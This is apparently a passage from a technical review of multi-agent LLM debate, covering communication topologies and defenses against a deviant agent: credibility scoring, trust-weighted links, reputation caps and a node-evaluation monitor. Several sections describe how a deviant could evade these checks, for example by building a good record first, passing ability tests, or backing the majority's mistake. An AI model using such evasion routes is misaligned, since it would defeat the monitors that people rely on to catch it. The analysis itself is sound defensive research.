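| GPT-4o-mini | 77.1 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.1 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.0 | 79.3 |

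For three of the four models, the extra exchanges brought no gain or a small loss. The exception was GPT-4.1, which gained mainly on grade-school word problems, where its score rose from 91.33% at round 3 to 96.00% at round 14. So longer debate can be worthwhile, but a designer would have to test whether it helps.

Stopping when the agents seemed settled was no better than stopping at a fixed round. Ending the main debates once the majority answer had stayed the same for two rounds gave 76.13% accuracy. Also requiring low disagreement and few changed answers gave 77.20%, but used about 50% more tokens than the fixed stop. Both rules measure whether the agents' answers have settled, which is a poor indicator of whether they are right.

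### Two exchanges on a ring of eight

Wang and colleagues stopped debates early only with random peers, and ran the ring for all 14 rounds. Their findings on early stopping may not apply to a ring, because how far an answer can spread in two exchanges differs between the two setups.

On a ring, an answer reaches two more agents per exchange. With random peers, each of the other seven agents has a 2/7 chance of reading the answer directly from its source in the first exchange. After that, agents can get the answer from any agent that has it, regardless of position. The table shows how many other agents one agent's answer can have reached, assuming every agent that receives it passes it on. The figures for random peers are averages calculated from the rule for drawing peers.

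| Exchanges | Ring | Two random peers | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.7 | 7 |

When the debate ends after two exchanges on the ring, three agents have had no chance to read a correction from the far side. In a longer debate, it would have reached them later. The benchmark results for rings don't show this loss, because those debates all ran long enough for an answer to reach everyone.

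Relaying may also weaken an answer. Li and colleagues tested one stronger model among five weaker ones. Accuracy averaged over the rounds was 67.0% with the stronger model at the center and 65.8% with it at the edge, a difference they attribute to information lost in the extra relay. But the difference is about one question out of 100, and some of it may arise because the stronger model's answers reach the others later.

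If one agent on a ring of eight has the right answer and the other seven share a wrong one, the right answer can get at most five votes in the final vote after two exchanges, and only if all four agents it reaches are persuaded. If one of the lone agent's two neighbors holds out, the answer can't spread on that side of the ring and gets at most three votes. The same limits apply to a lone deviant pressing a false claim, so stopping early limits false claims and corrections equally.

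## Can links be chosen so that errors are stopped and corrections pass?

A ring gives a false claim and its correction the same number of readers. To treat them differently, a designer has to estimate which agents are right before anyone knows the answer. The estimate can come from what the designer knows about the models, from how the agents answered earlier questions, or from the debate itself. Whatever the source, a deviant agent can try to get itself judged right, and an honest agent may be judged wrong.

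### Putting the strongest model in the middle

The simplest way to estimate which agent is right is to assume that stronger models are right more often. Li and colleagues relied on this assumption in a star of six agents, one running GPT-3.5 and five running the weaker Mistral 7B. The agents judged which of two chatbot replies was more harmless. A vote without debate was right 64.0% of the time, while debate was right 67.0% of the time with GPT-3.5 at the hub and 65.8% with it at the edge.

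However, which model is stronger depends on the task. A single GPT-3.5 agent scored 66.0% on harmlessness, compared with 58.2% for a single Mistral agent, but Mistral led on helpfulness by 60.8% to 56.5%. These comparisons are rough because the two models answered different numbers of questions. Still, a designer who made GPT-3.5 the hub for both tasks would probably have chosen the weaker model for helpfulness.

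If the trusted hub is the deviant, the outer agents read only its messages and can't pass corrections to one another. Li and colleagues didn't test this, but in the number game of Ju and colleagues, an insider at the hub almost eliminated agreement, while one at the edge did no harm. The gain from a good hub is small by comparison. Suppose a deviant costs 20 points more at the hub than at the edge. Giving the strongest model the hub then pays off only if the chance that it is deviant is below

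$$\frac{1.2}{1.2 + 20} \approx 6\%$$

Testing the models beforehand doesn't reduce that chance much, because a capable deviant can pass an ability test. In experiments by Nilayam and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b greatly helped or greatly harmed the Llama agents depending only on its prompt.

### Learning which links helped on earlier questions

EIB-Learner, the method that Shen and colleagues built after their injection experiments, learns from practice questions which links between agents to use. Two graph neural networks process a description of each agent's role and the text of the question. Each network represents every agent as a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes those numbers with the agent's neighbors' numbers, which roughly imitates agents reading one another. One network mixes along a chain to represent how sparse graphs hold back errors, and the other mixes across a complete graph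 to represent how dense graphs spread good answers.

Each network gives every pair of agents a score between 0 and 1. A third, smaller network reads the question and sets how much each view counts, with weights that add up to 1:

$$M_{\text{final}} = \alpha_{\text{dense}}\,M_{\text{dense}} + \alpha_{\text{sparse}}\,M_{\text{sparse}}$$

If a pair scores 0.9 in the dense view and 0.3 in the sparse one, and the dense view has a weight of 0.7, the final score is 0.72. The program then includes that link with a probability of 72%.

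To train the networks, the program draws several graphs for each of 40 or 60 practice questions, runs the agents on each graph and checks the group's answers. It then adjusts the networks to make the graphs that led to right answers more likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the training doesn't label which messages were errors and which were corrections. The program also draws the links before any agent has answered, so they can reflect which roles tend to help with a kind of question, but not which agent is right about the current one.

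With GPT-4o agents, EIB-Learner averaged 91.38% on six benchmarks. The next best method, G-Designer, which also learns its links, averaged 90.04%, and a random graph averaged 85.33%. On four of the six benchmarks, EIB-Learner led G-Designer by about five questions or fewer. On the other two, both sets of mathematics problems, it led by about 18 questions out of 1,319 and about 16 out of 1,000.

Shen and colleagues also removed parts of the method and tested it on three of the benchmarks. The full version averaged 91.08% accuracy, which fell to 89.31% without the sparse view and to 87.51% without the dense one. If the sparse view holds back errors and the dense view passes on good answers, as intended, then passing on good answers mattered about twice as much. That would make sense for a group of GPT-4o agents that are usually right and include no deviant.

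A simpler explanation is that the sparse view alone may contain less information about the group, because on a chain a network mixes in information about distant agents only after several steps. The sparse view also helped only when its weight could vary with the question. When the program just added the two views, accuracy was 88.37%, lower than with the dense view alone.

Shen and colleagues did include a deviant in one test, using a prompt attack that lowered accuracy by up to 11.8% in chains and trees and by 1.24% with EIB-Learner. If this was on their 153 MMLU questions, 1.24 points is about two questions. They don't say whether the attack was also present during training. If it was, EIB-Learner could have learned to avoid the attacked role, which helps only against a deviant known in advance. A deviant that behaves well on the practice questions would get good links and keep them, because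 the scores don't depend on what an agent writes in the debate.

Shen and colleagues ran their injection experiment on graphs from two earlier learning methods, AgentPrune and AgentDropout, and found them no better than random graphs of moderate density. They didn't repeat the experiment on EIB-Learner's graphs, which would have shown directly whether these graphs stop errors and pass corrections. They also don't report how many honest agents lost their links.

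### Weighting agents by their record

A designer can also keep a running score for each agent. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent at a default such as 0.5. After each question, a judge model rates the group's answer with a reward *r* between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it, *c*. The update is

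$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} \times (1 + \eta\,c\,r)$$

where η sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.5, an agent responsible for 40% of a completely wrong answer drops from 0.5 to 0.4. A coordinator model sees the scores and takes them into account when it writes the final answer. The scores affect the links in only one of the designs, a chain that places agents in order of credibility. Another design draws six of the ten possible links at random for each question.

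This method had the hardest test in one respect, because three of the five agents were deviant. With random links and Qwen2.5-7B agents, the scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% on GSM8K and from 17.5% to 43% on mathematics and statistics questions from MMLU. With the small Llama 3.2 model on GSM8K, the gain was 8 points with random links and 20 on the ordered chain. But on open-ended research questions, Mistral 7B lost 7 points when the scores were used on the ordered chain.

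On GSM8K, a plain majority vote beat the credibility scores, even though most of the voters were deviant. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the deviants sometimes switched to the right answer, perhaps because honest agents persuaded them or because they were hiding. Any defense looks better against deviants that give up this easily. On MMLU, accuracy stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were deviant, but this is only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

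The credibility scores depend on how reliable the judge is. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the small Llama model as judge cut Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. On programming problems, even GPT-4o mini was too unreliable a judge. A single agent solved 32% of 50 problems before any communication, while the group with credibility scores solved 12–16%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that with a better judge, giving it the task directly might be more effective. They plot the deviant agents losing credibility, but don't count how often an honest agent lost it too.

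A deviant agent can build up a good record and then use it to get a wrong answer accepted. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ten agents try to find the center of a circle. Seven honest agents get it right, and three deviants with excellent records submit the same wrong answer. If votes are weighted by record, the deviants win once each has more than 7/3 times an honest agent's weight.

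MiniRep adjusts each agent's record using its current answer. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, another program looks for signs of manipulation, and agents whose answers have more support from others score higher. MiniRep also caps the total weight of agents that run on the same model. Zhang and colleagues tested it on MATH problems under 112 conditions, combining seven types of attack, four mixes of models and four choices of which agents were deviant. MiniRep averaged 61.95% under attack, against 54.37% for the best alternative. It also led by 7.5 points without an attack, so much of its lead may come from better voting in general. MiniRep acts only on the final decision, so it doesn't stop a deviant from persuading other agents during the debate.

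### Choosing links by confidence and disagreement

DySCo, the method in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, chooses new links in every round. Each agent reads the two others with the highest link scores. For a reader *i* and a sender *j*, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \alpha T_j + \beta c_j + \gamma D_{ij} + \delta H_{ij} - \eta L_j$$

Here *T* is the sender's trust score, *c* is its stated confidence, *D* is 1 if the two agents disagree and 0 if they agree, *H* is the relevance of the sender's role, and *L* is the cost of reading its message. Senders write a short critique instead of passing on their full reasoning. After each round, the program updates trust:

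$$T_{\text{next}} = \lambda T + (1-\lambda)\,[\rho V + (1-\rho)A]$$

*V* is a verifier's rating of the agent's reasoning, and *A* is the agent's agreement with the majority. The final vote weights each agent by its trust and confidence.

The test used six GPT-3.5 agents, up to three rounds, and 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Agents read | GSM8K | LogiQA | StrategyQA | Tokens per GSM8K question |
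|---|---|---|---|---|
| All others | 82.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 | 14,800 |
| Two neighbors on a ring | 80.1 | 74.3 | 82.0 | 4,200 |
| Two random peers | 80.5 | 74.5 | 81.8 | 4,200 |
| The two most trusted | 81.8 | 75.6 | 83.1 | 4,200 |
| The two DySCo selects | 84.3 | 78.5 | 85.4 | 4,500 |

DySCo beat random peers by about 11 or 12 questions out of 300 on each benchmark, a larger gain than Wang and colleagues found for any method of choosing peers. But DySCo also has a verifier and a weighted vote, and no test combined these with random links, so its choice of links may account for only part of the gain.

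None of these tests included a deviant, so they can't show whether DySCo limits a deviant's influence. The link formula suggests that DySCo could give a deviant a large audience. The default weights are 0.30 for trust, 0.20 for confidence and 0.25 for disagreement, and all six agents start with a trust of 1/6. Suppose five honest agents agree with one another at a confidence of 0.8, while a deviant disagrees and claims a confidence of 1.0. If role relevance and message cost are the same for everyone, the deviant's link score is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.50, and an honest agent's is 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21. All five honest agents would read the deviant, as they would on a complete graph, but each would read only one other honest agent.

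An honest agent with a lone correction would also get all five readers, instead of the two it would have on a ring. But its trust would then fall because it disagrees with the majority. Readers see the trust scores, and the prompt tells them to give more weight to trusted agents. DySCo warns that trust may reward agents that were right by accident early on and may make minority reasoning less visible, and it suggests adding some exploratory links. It doesn't count how often an honest agent lost trust for being right.

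### Cutting off a suspect

*Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with every agent messaging every other and cuts off the agent that looks deviant. A separate language model reads each message and the receiver's response, and grades the pair +1 for agreement, 0 for neutral and −1 for disagreement. In the last round, an agent scores +1 if its answer matches the group's decision and −1 if it doesn't. The program then works backward, calculating an agent's score in each earlier round as the average, over everyone it wrote to, of the grade multiplied by the receiver's later score.

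The program averages each agent's scores over the rounds and measures how far that average is from the other agents' averages. If the mean distance is at least 1.5, it blocks the agent's outgoing messages. Both unusually high and unusually low scores count, because a successful attack should leave the attacker with a very high score and a failed one with a very low score.

In the main test, five GPT-4o agents answered 500 MMLU questions, with one of them prompted to argue for wrong answers. Their accuracy was 89% without the attack, 76% with it, and 86% with the attack and the defense. The program identified the deviant about 91% of the time. The defense also raised accuracy from 74% to 90% when the deviant copied another agent's message and changed it slightly.

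When the program missed the deviant, it cut off the agents that the attack had affected most. Wu and colleagues argue that this still helps, because those agents were spreading the false claim. But these agents were honest, and cutting them off also blocks any correction they might write later.

Wu and colleagues don't report how often the program cuts off an agent when none is deviant. That rate matters a lot if deviants are rare. Suppose one debate in twenty includes a deviant, and the program catches 93% of them but also cuts off an honest agent in 10% of the other debates. In 1,000 debates, it would catch about 47 deviants and cut off 95 honest agents.

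The best available evidence on how much false alarms hurt accuracy comes from a test without an attack. The defense changed accuracy from 90% to 89% when all the agents were equals, and from 87% to 89% in a hierarchy, so false alarms can't have done much damage overall. But GPT-4o agents that are right 90% of the time rarely form a mistaken majority for a lone agent to correct, so harder questions would give a fairer test.

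### The lone dissenter

Suppose six agents debate on a complete graph. Agents 1 to 5 are honest, but agents 1 to 4 share a mistake and only agent 5 has the right answer. Agent 6 is deviant. They exchange messages once, no agent changes its answer, and the majority answer wins. The table shows the results of applying Wu and colleagues' rule to this group. The last row shows the case the rule is meant for, in which all five honest agents are right.

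| Situation | Distance of agents 1–4 | Distance of agent 5 (honest and right) | Distance of agent 6 (deviant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 6 presses a different wrong answer | 0.72 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Agent 6 backs the shared mistake | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Agents 1 to 5 are all right | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.00 |

In the first case, agents 5 and 6 get the same score because each disagrees with everyone and the score depends only on disagreement. Both scores are just below the cutoff of 1.5, but lowering it to catch the deviant would also cut off the only correct agent.

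The second case is worse. The deviant supports a false claim that most of the group already believes, instead of inventing one, so it gets the same score as the majority and the program cuts off agent 5. The numbers are the same as in the last row, with the honest agent and the deviant swapped.

Persuasiveness doesn't distinguish corrections from errors either. An agent that convinces all five others in a single exchange has a distance of 1.0 whether its answer is right or wrong, so the rule would let through both successful corrections and successful attacks.

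DySCo's trust scores have a similar problem. If λ = ρ = 0.5 and the verifier gives every agent 0.5 because it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, then after one update agents 1 to 4 each have a trust of 0.458 and agent 5 has 0.208. If all five are equally confident, the shared mistake leads the right answer by almost nine to one in the weighted vote, compared with four to one in a plain vote. Even if the verifier gave agent 5 the top score and agents 1 to 4 zero, all five would only have equal trust, and the right answer would still lose the vote.

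Losing agent 5 removes the group's best chance of correcting itself. Hu and colleagues' theorem, as summarized in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, relies on at least one answer that strongly fits the truth, and here only agent 5's does. Zhao and colleagues found that with Qwen3-4B agents, at least one agent had the right answer more often than the debate ended on it, so the group missed correct answers it could have recovered.

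Credibility scoring can treat agent 5 more fairly because it rewards agents based on the judge's rating, not on agreement. If the judge recognizes the mistake, the agents that produced the group's answer lose credibility, while agent 5 keeps its score because it contributed little to that answer. If the judge makes the same mistake, those agents gain credibility and agent 5 falls behind. Over many questions, an honest dissenter that is often right could build a good record, but only if the judge is usually more accurate than the majority.

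MiniRep's cap on agents that share a model could also help. If agents 1 to 4 are copies of one model, their agreement may reflect a single error, and the cap keeps them from counting as four independent sources. In the extreme case, the program would count them as one source. The three answers would then have equal support, so the shared mistake would lose its advantage, but agent 5's answer would still be tied with agent 6's. To separate those two, someone has to check the answers themselves, either the agents that read them, as in the method of Lee and colleagues, or a verifier. MiniRep's verifier is a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a question that misled four larger agents may well mislead it too.
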